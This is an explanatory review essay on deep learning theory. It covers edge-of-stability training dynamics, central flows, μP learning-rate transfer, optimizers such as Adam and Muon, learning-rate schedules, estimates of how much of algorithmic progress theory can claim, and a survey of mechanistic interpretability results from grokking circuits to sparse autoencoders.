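Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that when networks are trained on all their data at every step, the sharpness rises to 2/η and then stays at or just above that value while the network continues to learn. In one run with η = 0.01, a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images reached a sharpness of 200. Its weights began to swing back and forth in the sharpest direction, as the parabola predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. Instead of diverging, the loss then resumed its fall, with many small rises along the way.

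In another run, they let a network settle at a sharpness of 200 and then cut the learning rate, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new limit. They saw the same overall behavior in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

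Following the classical advice would have required many more training steps. In VGG, one of the image networks, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if the steps were tiny. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

The threshold 2/η comes from classical theory, and in 2020 Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues conjectured that training pushes the sharpness up to a stability limit. They ran no full-batch experiments, so the prediction came before the measurement. But neither their conjecture nor classical theory explained how a network could keep learning once the sharpness reached that limit.

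There is also no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that it rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. In the infinitely wide lazy limit it doesn't rise at all, so the neural tangent kernel doesn't capture the effect. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes two conditions for the rise: the sharpness must start below the level at which it would stabilize, and the effective learning rate must allow it to increase. These conditions describe when the sharpness rises, but they don't identify what property of a network or its data drives the rise.

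### Why training survives

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the survival in 2022. A loss with two weights is enough to show how their mechanism, self-stabilization, works:

loss = ½sx² − cs

Here x is the position across a valley and s is the position along it. The valley floor slopes downward as s increases, and the walls get steeper because the curvature across the valley is s. One step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηs and adds η(c − x²/2) to s.

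At first x is tiny, so the sharpness s rises steadily. Once s passes 2/η, x starts to alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2c, these swings are large enough to make s fall. Soon s is below 2/η again, x shrinks, and the cycle starts over.

The same thing happens in a network because the slope of the loss at a displaced point contains an extra term, ½x² times the slope of the sharpness. This term depends on third derivatives of the loss, but the usual analysis stops at second derivatives. Damian and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. In *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, a talk about this work, Cohen (2026) concluded that gradient descent converges because it keeps the curvature small, not because the curvature was already small.

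The analysis covers networks that are unstable in one direction at a time. Real networks are usually unstable in several directions at once, and the swings interact in complicated and often chaotic ways.

### Central flows

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by predicting the smooth path around which the weights swing, rather than each swing. They call this path the central flow.

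For one unstable direction, the path follows the equation

rate of change of weights = −η × (slope of loss + ½ × average x² × slope of sharpness)

The only unknown is the average of x², which measures the size of the swings. The researchers found it by requiring the sharpness to stay at exactly 2/η, as it does in experiments. In the valley example, s stays constant on average only if the average of x² is 2c. With several unstable directions, a similar requirement still gives a unique answer.

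The theory takes one fact from experiment, that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and predicts the path of the weights, the size of their swings and the smoothed loss curve. It also separates two effects of a higher learning rate, which moves the weights faster but confines them to flatter regions.

They tested the central flow on six kinds of network: a convolutional network, a 20-layer ResNet, a small vision transformer, an LSTM (an older design for sequences), a small sequence transformer and a Mamba model (a newer alternative to the transformer). The image networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures from four classes. The others learned to sort lists of eight numbers, mostly from 1,000 examples. After 10 to 15 ordinary steps, the central flow and gradient descent started from the same weights and ran separately.

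The evidence is impressive, though mostly in plots. In the vision transformer, the sharpness reached its limit around step 2,900, and the curvature in a second direction reached the same limit around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while the path for infinitely small steps drifted far from them. Later, three directions were unstable, and the theory correctly predicted the average size of the swings in each, even though the swings looked erratic.

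The method also works for RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight and is similar to the widely used Adam. Unexpectedly, the theory suggested that the swings speed up training by steering the network toward flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues (2024) removed this steering from their equations, the path led into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. Because they changed only one thing, this result is better evidence for the mechanism than a close match between predicted and actual training would be.

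The theory's predictions get worse at high learning rates and after large spikes. They are also less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than with squared error. Units with sharp corners, such as the common ReLU, also cause problems, although the theory still predicted the overall loss curve for a network whose units were very close to ReLUs. The theory does not cover momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, or training on small batches.

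A central flow also can't replace a training run, because computing it requires repeatedly finding the sharpest directions and their third derivatives, which takes far more work than training the network. The tests therefore used little data. The authors expect the theory to hold at larger scales, since researchers have seen the edge of stability on ImageNet and in translation models, but the authors lacked the compute to check.

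The central flow was originally derived heuristically. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a mathematical limit in which gradient descent formally becomes the central flow. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the oscillations, so that they lag behind the sharpness. This reproduces the sharpness's initial overshoot of 2/η, which the central flow leaves out, though the predicted oscillations don't fully match the real ones. In a test on a convolutional network, the paths predicted by Edge Flow and the central flow stayed closer to each other than either did to the actual weights.

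### Small batches and language models

In practice, engineers train on small random batches, using stochastic gradient descent or a variant. The sharpness then usually levels off below 2/η or doesn't settle. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024), Andreyev and Beneventano argue that batch sharpness reaches the limit instead. They define batch sharpness as the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. They prove that training becomes unstable when batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η, even if the ordinary sharpness is lower.

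Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the ordinary sharpness stops early. Random batches keep jostling the weights across the valley, so the swings push the sharpness down before it reaches the limit. If the noise in the slope across the valley has variance v, the sharpness in the valley example settles below 2/η by

gap = ηv / 4c

The general formula also includes how steeply the sharpness varies from place to place. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, so a batch 20 times as large should make the gap one-twentieth the size.

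They tested this on small networks and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 when it used all the data, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap in sharpness with full-batch training thus shrank from 17 to 0.4 as the batch size rose from 50 to 1,000. The theory predicts a drop to about 0.85. Across all batch sizes, the gap scaled as batch size to the power −1.27, rather than the predicted −1. Most of the mismatch seems to come from the noise, which scaled as batch size to the power −1.21, and not from the link between noise and sharpness.

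Researchers already knew that smaller batches lead to lower sharpness, so the test of the theory was the rate at which the gap shrinks, which it predicted fairly closely. Its prediction of the gap's absolute size is much less secure because it depends heavily on how one measures the sharpness's tendency to rise. Liao and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted gaps to match the measured one at a batch size of 50 before comparing the others. The effect can be much larger than in their main example. One convolutional network's sharpness settled at about 131 with batches of 50, compared with 202 when each step used all the data.

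Work on language models is at an earlier stage, with researchers still trying to establish whether the edge of stability describes how these models train. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) addresses this question. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, a newer optimizer, in models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. These models are far larger than the networks used to test central flows, but still small compared with commercial models.

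In the slides for the 2026 talk, Cohen wrote that finding a better training algorithm wasn't the immediate goal of this work, and that practical uses might come within a month or take years.

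## What model builders have taken from theory

Adoption could indicate which theory is useful, because engineers who adopt a method are betting money that it works. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, still write that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". The clearest exception is a rule for adjusting the learning rate as a network gets wider. Builders found most other methods by trial and error, including the ones that seem to have saved the most compute.

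### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

The best learning rate usually depends on a network's size. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the best rate shifted roughly tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Searching for the best rate directly on a model with billions of parameters takes too much compute. Their solution, maximal update parameterization (μP), rescales a network so that settings tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one. It comes from the rich infinite-width limit, in which features keep changing during training.

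In the scaling argument, a unit in a hidden layer of width n multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum is only about √n times a typical term. A training step moves each weight in a direction that depends on its own input, so the effects of the changes add up instead of cancelling. Adam, long the standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the unit's output changes by about n × η. To keep that change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n.

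Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.0032. One step can then change a unit's output by about 256 × 0.0032 = 0.82. At width 8,192, the same rate would change it by about 26, which would overwhelm anything the unit had learned. Each unit in the wider network has 32 times as many inputs, so μP divides the rate by 32, to 0.0001, which brings the change back to about 0.82.

μP uses different rules for other layers. It keeps the embedding table's learning rate at 0.0032, because a token selects one row of the table regardless of the network's width. It also starts the output weights smaller and changes how attention scores scale with width. Lowering a single learning rate for the whole network would stop the hidden layers from becoming unstable, but the embeddings would hardly learn.

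The fairest of the 2022 tests, on translation, gave both methods the same total compute and repeated each search 25 times. Tuning a model a quarter as wide and copying its settings to the full model with μP gave a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang and colleagues tuned a 13-million-parameter model. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once, and the test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an existing, well-tuned recipe.

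They also tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a 40-million-parameter model. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the final training run. The larger model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings. They disclose that the rerun mistakenly used a different kind of attention and that the μP model trained at higher numerical precision, so some of the improvement may not be due to μP.

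Model builders have adopted μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented models that use μP or a variant, including ones from the Falcon team and Cohere. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes another such model and names Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM as typical earlier users. The evidence for the largest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest μP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a μP paper that OpenAI staff coauthored.

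### Where the transfer fails

The theory behind μP covers changes in a model's width but not its depth. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports a test in which a learning rate tuned on a small 12-layer image model carried over well to wider models but not to a much deeper one. The failure on the deeper model therefore doesn't contradict the theory.

Later work extended the argument to depth. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds more terms. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduces CompleteP, which scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers. With CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed stable from 2 to 128 layers, but it shifted under plain μP and under a version that used the square root of the number of layers. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports transfer across width and depth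 together, for both AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) and Muon.

μP also seems to work partly for a reason that isn't in its derivation. Weight decay shrinks every weight at each step, usually by the fraction η × λ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. Over a long run, this shrinking balances the growth from updates, and the size of an update relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). When μP divides η by 32 and leaves λ alone, relative updates end up 5.7 times smaller, as the theory prescribes. But several groups had found that learning rates transfer well only if λ is also multiplied by 32, which leaves the relative updates unchanged and so cancels μP's correction.

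Kosson and colleagues traced the conflict to μP's assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the weights do, by a factor that grows as √n. In their LLaMA-style language models, this held only briefly before the factor fell to about 1 at every width, leaving nothing to correct. Large batches are one cause, since an update computed from one example lines up perfectly with that example's input, but an update averaged over thousands cannot line up with all of them. They conclude that μP acts mainly as a form of warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace it.

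Other experiments fit this account. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found transfer unreliable when warmup took up only 1–5% of training and much better at 10%, although μP's derivation doesn't include warmup. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) found the same best learning rate for models with 0.24 to 8.02 billion parameters, but each model was trained on only 1.3 billion tokens. For the largest model, that is about one token for every six parameters, while the usual compute-optimal ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. A run this short mostly tests the phase when the theory's assumptions are most likely to hold.

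Tuning a small model is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing with width while the loss is still improving. If the loss had stopped improving too, nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues noticed that the learning rate settles first but could not explain why. Model builders had relied on this effect for years before *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) appeared.

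### Choosing a batch size

Larger batches reduce the noise in each step, so training needs fewer steps but uses more examples. Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a simple model of this trade-off in 2018, in which B is the batch size and B* is the critical batch size:

steps = fewest possible steps × (1 + B*/B)

examples = fewest possible examples × (1 + B/B*)

If B* is 1,000, a batch of 1,000 takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch of 10,000 takes only 1.1 times the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum examples. The right choice depends on whether time or compute is scarcer. OpenAI measured gradient noise, which determines B* in this model, to help choose GPT-3's batch size.

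Theory also helped engineers adjust the learning rate to the batch size. Those using stochastic gradient descent had a rule of thumb that they could double the learning rate when they doubled the batch size. Theorists explained the rule by treating training as a continuous random process. Simon and colleagues recount that extending this analysis to adaptive optimizers such as Adam gave a different rule, in which the learning rate grows with the square root of the batch size.

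### Optimizers

Adam shows how little a proof can matter to adoption. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2014 with a proof that it converges on convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found an error in the proof and gave simple convex problems on which Adam converges to the wrong answer.

In a version of their example, one weight must stay between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. The slopes add up to 1 per round, so the weight should fall. But if Adam has a very short memory, it rescales each slope to about the same size, so it takes one step down and two steps up in every round, and the weight ends at 1, the worst possible value. Adam's usual, longer memory avoids the problem in this case. Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected version of Adam with a valid proof, but most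 engineers kept using the original or AdamW.

Adam rescales the change to each weight separately. Shampoo, which Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer proposed in 2018 with a convergence guarantee for convex problems, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and rescales changes to combinations of rows and columns. Muon, introduced by Keller Jordan and colleagues in 2024, splits the proposed change to a weight matrix into separate patterns and makes their strengths roughly equal. If the strengths are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary step goes almost entirely into the first pattern, while Muon moves the weights about equally along all three. Shampoo would do the same if it kept no memory of earlier steps and Muon used no momentum.

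*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) notes that Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, all leading open models, were trained with Muon, and cites a finding that Muon is twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. To make Muon work at scale, the team behind Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens, added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, according to *MuonAll* (2025). *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of a family of Portuguese models chose Muon after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which its gradients fluctuated less than AdamW's.

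Theory suggested the kind of update Muon uses, but builders relied on trials to decide whether to use it. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) argues that existing explanations imply a lasting advantage, whereas Muon usually progresses quickly at first and slows later. Builders still have little guidance on when it will beat AdamW. Simon and colleagues' list of the field's open problems includes why either optimizer beats plain stochastic gradient descent on language models.

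### Learning-rate schedules

Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, and two schedules for doing so came from experiments. The cosine schedule, popular since 2017, lowers the rate along a smooth curve. A newer schedule holds it constant for most of the run and then reduces it to zero in a cooldown, during which the loss drops suddenly.

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, compared these loss curves with a bound for stochastic gradient descent on convex problems. If D is the distance from the starting weights to the solution and G limits the size of the slopes, the expected excess loss after T steps at a well-chosen constant rate is at most

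(D × G / √T) × √(1 + H)

where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1), which grows like the logarithm of T. At 100,000 steps the second factor is about 3.6. With a cooldown over the last fifth of training, it is about 2.7 and stops growing with T. Plotted over time, the bound has nearly the same shape as the measured loss of a 210-million-parameter language model, including the sudden drop. It also implies that the best starting rate for a cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for a schedule with a short cooldown, as engineers had already observed.

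The theory also led to new advice on setting the learning rate. Under the bound, if a rate was tuned for 50,000 steps and training is then extended to 100,000 or 200,000, the rate should be multiplied by 0.525 or 0.375, respectively, for the added steps. This lowered the loss by only about 0.01, but reaching the same loss with the old rate would have taken 6–7% more training. In another test, the theory predicted that replacing a cooldown over the last fifth of the run with a steady decline over the whole run would roughly double the best starting rate, and the measured change matched almost perfectly.

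A bound is an upper limit, so real losses need not follow its shape. Language models also have non-convex loss surfaces, and these models were trained with AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. Schaipp and colleagues say they have no explanation for the match between the bound and real losses. The theory is still useful because its predictions save compute.

### How much of the progress theory can claim

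Counting adopted methods gives a minor tweak the same weight as a major invention. It would be better to weight each method by the compute it saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates these savings by changing one component of a small language model at a time and comparing how whole designs scale. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of where each method came from.

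| Change | Reduction in training compute | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold at 2023 scale, extrapolated | Engineering and experiment |
| Kaplan's to Chinchilla's split between model size and data | 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, calculated | Fitted scaling law |
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87-fold | Trial, with analysis later |
| Stochastic gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67-fold | Partly theoretical, with a faulty proof |
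| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44-fold | Derived from a requirement about relative positions |
| GeLU to SwiGLU units | 1.17-fold | Trial |
| Choice among common learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05-fold | Trial, matched to theory later |

The small gains overlap. If the effects of four of the modern components multiplied, replacing them with older ones would have reduced the total gain by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33.

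Ashish Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer in 2017 so that training could process all the words in a sentence at once, and they chose its details by testing translation quality. No theorem predicted that it would scale better than the LSTM. The inventors of batch normalization said it worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable, but in a later experiment, networks with batch normalization trained well even when researchers deliberately disturbed those distributions. Noam Shazeer, who introduced the SwiGLU activation function, credited "divine benevolence" for its success and offered no other explanation.

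Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the methods they could account for together cut the compute needed for a given loss 3,360-fold by 2023. Because gains multiply, they measure each method's share on a logarithmic scale. The transformer accounts for 72%, the Chinchilla rule for 16% and everything else for 12%. Crediting theory with all of the last 12% would bring its share to 28% only if the Chinchilla rule, which came from fitting curves to experiments, were counted too. Theory's true share is probably well below even 12%, since several of the smaller changes also came from trial and error.

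These percentages depend on a long extrapolation, from LSTM experiments that used less than about 10¹⁷ operations to an estimate for 10²². Changing the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% can put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes the extrapolation and argues that better data probably explains much of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on different combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Little of the gain from data can be credited to theory, because curators mostly judge a filter by training a model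 on the data it keeps.

Both studies leave out the kind of saving that theory has been best at producing. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates at eleven sizes for each design and fitted a curve to the results, so a method that reduces the compute needed for such searches adds nothing to their total. Patel and Han think model research was valuable mainly because it made very large runs possible, by preventing instabilities that never appear in small experiments.

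### Who deserves the credit

*The point of deep learning theory (and this blog)*, a post on the blog Under the Assumptions, distinguishes theory that guided or refined practice from theory that mostly organized what practitioners already knew. Publication dates settle some cases. For example, an analysis from 2025 can't have guided engineers who adopted the cosine schedule years earlier, although it can guide someone extending a training run today.

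μP is harder to classify. Before it existed, OpenAI had already used lower learning rates for larger models. In the GPT-3 family of 2020, the rate fell from 0.0006 at width 768 to 0.00006 at width 12,288, a tenfold reduction for a sixteenfold increase in width. Builders had thus come close to the 1/n rule by trial. What they lacked was the separate treatment of each kind of layer, and a reason to trust the rule at a size nobody had tried. It would be fair to credit the theory with these, but not with the whole saving from tuning small models.

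Theory can also save work by ruling options out. Simon and colleagues describe an analysis of how the learning rate and starting weights could change with a network's width. Every choice that lets the network train without blowing up leads to either the lazy limit or the rich one. Engineers who want the network to learn features can therefore skip the lazy scalings without testing them. Technical reports seldom mention experiments that theory made unnecessary, so a count of adopted methods will miss this benefit.

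## How much of a trained network can be explained from the inside

Engineers can adopt a method that works without knowing what the resulting network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by identifying a trained network's internal parts and computations. Simon and colleagues compare this field to biology and compare learning mechanics, their proposed theory of training, to physics. Interpretability researchers have recovered whole algorithms from very small networks and fragments from very large ones. They have also reported many percentages, but these don't form a trend.

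### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that represents a concept, and a circuit is a group of connected features that carries out a computation. Dario Amodei's essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes an example from image networks, in which a unit that detects cars combines signals from units that detect wheels lower in the picture with other evidence. Language models are harder to interpret because superposition makes most of their units respond to a mix of unrelated concepts, so researchers look for combinations of units instead.

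A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Texas might still play no part in the model's answer, so researchers intervene to find out. They can test whether a part is necessary for a behavior by deleting it and seeing whether the behavior disappears. They can test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient by deleting everything outside it and seeing whether the behavior survives. They can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model Claude kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

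### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known complete explanation of a trained network is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer with about 227,000 weights to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so the correct answer for 100 and 20 is 7. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

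The network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 notches, on which each number n sits 14 × n notches from the top, going around as often as necessary. The number 100 sits at notch 44, because 1,400 notches make twelve full turns plus 44, and 20 sits at notch 54. Adding the two rotations leads to notch 98, which is exactly where 7 sits. The network represents each position by its sine and cosine and combines them using the school formula

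cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the combined rotation. The number 7 gets the maximum score of 1. But 15 sits one notch away and scores 0.998, so a single dial barely separates them. The network uses five dials, on which each number moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 notches, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score about 1.4.

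Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing everything from the output except the five dials cut the loss by 70%, so the unexplained part had been doing slight harm. Blocking the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output made the network do worse than guessing.

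The explanation also accounted for grokking. The network fitted its training pairs early but got the others right only after about 10,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss using only the five dials and found that the rotation algorithm had been forming since about step 1,400. The sudden improvement came when weight decay removed the memorized answers. But they needed the finished algorithm to see this, and could not have predicted when the improvement would come.

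Even for this task, changing the hyperparameters has led networks to learn different circuits, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. Multiplication looked even harder to explain, because the networks seemed to use every possible dial at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the way researchers had ordered the numbers. With remainders after dividing by 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The numbers 2 and 6 are second and third on that list, and adding their places gives the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder of 2 × 6 = 12. When researchers listed the numbers in this kind of order, they found that the network was again adding rotations, so a network can look inexplicable just because researchers are describing it the wrong way.

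### From single circuits to commercial models

Early work on language models explained one narrow behavior at a time. In 2021, Anthropic researchers found mechanisms for copying text and continuing repeated sequences. In 2022, another group traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the circuit they found was complicated. It contained more than two dozen attention heads and left out the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in each block.

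By 2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to search for features in commercial models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a dictionary of up to millions. Its training penalizes inaccurate copies and the use of too many features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei, the company's chief executive, guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

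A count of features also doesn't show how much of the model's computation they capture. Researchers measure that by replacing the original activity with the autoencoder's copy and checking how much worse the model's predictions get. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on a single layer of GPT-4 that used a dictionary of 16 million patterns. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted only as well as it had after 10% of its pretraining, so its "pretraining compute recovered" was 10%.

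In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to connect features into circuits for individual prompts. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". To draw the graph, researchers replace the model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer does to its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that these replacement models give the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the prompts from a large text collection.

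On any one prompt, researchers can make the match exact by adding error terms, which supply whatever the transcoders miss. In a related kind of circuit described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing these terms severely disrupted the model. Two scores measure how much a graph relies on them. Completeness is the average share of the influence on each node that comes from readable features. The replacement score is stricter because it follows whole paths from input to output. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the averages over 100 prompts were about 0.9 and 0.6. The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If readable features supply 90% of the influence at each of five steps, they account for only 59%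 of the whole path.

Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed a model's weights instead of its activity. They split 24 weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 pieces, of which only 205 on average mattered for any one token. When they weakened the other pieces by random amounts, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, about what training with 27% of the pretraining compute would achieve. When they removed those pieces completely, the loss matched training with only 8% to 12% of the compute. They then searched for the most damaging way to weaken the pieces that supposedly didn't matter. After 20 rounds of searching, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions were nothing like the original's. They did understand some pieces well enough to change how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

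Other researchers make networks easier to explain by training them differently. Gao's group trained new models with few internal connections and found that circuits of only about half a dozen units and attention channels produced behaviors roughly as complex as the one with Anna and Tom. This is a large simplification, but it applies only to the new models and not to the circuit in GPT-2.

| Year | Network | Part explained | Measure | Result |
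|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | One kind of sentence | Size of circuit | Over two dozen attention heads |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer, about 227,000 | Addition with remainders | Change in loss when only the explained part of the output remains | 70% lower |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features | Number found | Over 30 million, of perhaps a billion or more |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | One layer | Pretraining compute recovered | 10% |
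| 2025 | Replacement models with transcoders | Feed-forward layers | Same most likely next token | About 50% of prompts |
| 2026 | GPT-2 and Llama, 1 billion | Single prompts | Completeness; replacement score | About 0.95; 0.8 |
| 2026 | Four-layer language model, 67 million | 24 weight matrices | Pretraining compute recovered | 8–27% |

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The same result can look poor or excellent depending on the scale used to report it. Bushnaq and colleagues' model predicts one of 50,277 tokens, so random guessing would give a loss of about 10.8. A loss of 2.84 recovers 98% of the original model's improvement over guessing, but it corresponds to only 27% of that model's pretraining compute, because the last small reductions in loss take most of the training. Only two results in the table share a measure, and one covers a single layer of a very large model while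 the other covers nearly all of a tiny one.

Researchers also choose which behaviors to explain. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A high success rate on such tasks is weak evidence that the same methods could explain a model's behavior in an ordinary conversation, and even weaker evidence that they could explain it in a long programming job.

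The tests used to check an explanation can favor the wrong one. Deleting everything outside a circuit changes the signals the circuit normally receives, so the circuit may behave differently than it does in the intact network. Geng (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits that automated methods had found in language models. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, a standard test gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behavior less well.

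Even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee understanding, since an exact copy of the network would get one too. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point about their own method, which is why they also reward it for finding simple pieces. Someone still has to work out what the pieces do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) report that software can increasingly locate circuits, but explaining them still takes a lot of human labor. They tested AI agents on this job with 84 mostly artificial circuits whose functions were known. The agents were promising, but reliably checking their explanations remained the main obstacle.

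*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), avoids some of these problems by setting a much stricter standard. ARC wants an explanation that lets someone estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. The explanation is complete if it leaves no more bits of surprise than training used to select the network. This standard rules out vague explanations and exhaustive lists of cases.

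ARC applied the standard to networks that find the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 weights and sequences of two numbers, the reasoning gave an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC also more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights. A larger network has 432 weights, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers couldn't derive that accuracy, although they worked out that some of the network's 16 units keep track of the largest number so far, and even built a more accurate network by hand.

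The addition network that Nanda and colleagues "fully" reverse-engineered is about 7,000 times the size of ARC's 32-weight network. The sizes differ because ARC required far more of an explanation, not because researchers lost that much ground between 2023 and 2026.

### Amodei's race

Amodei's essay, from April 2025, describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He was willing to bet that within five to ten years, interpretability would work like an MRI scan, reliably diagnosing problems in even very advanced models. But he also thought that AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

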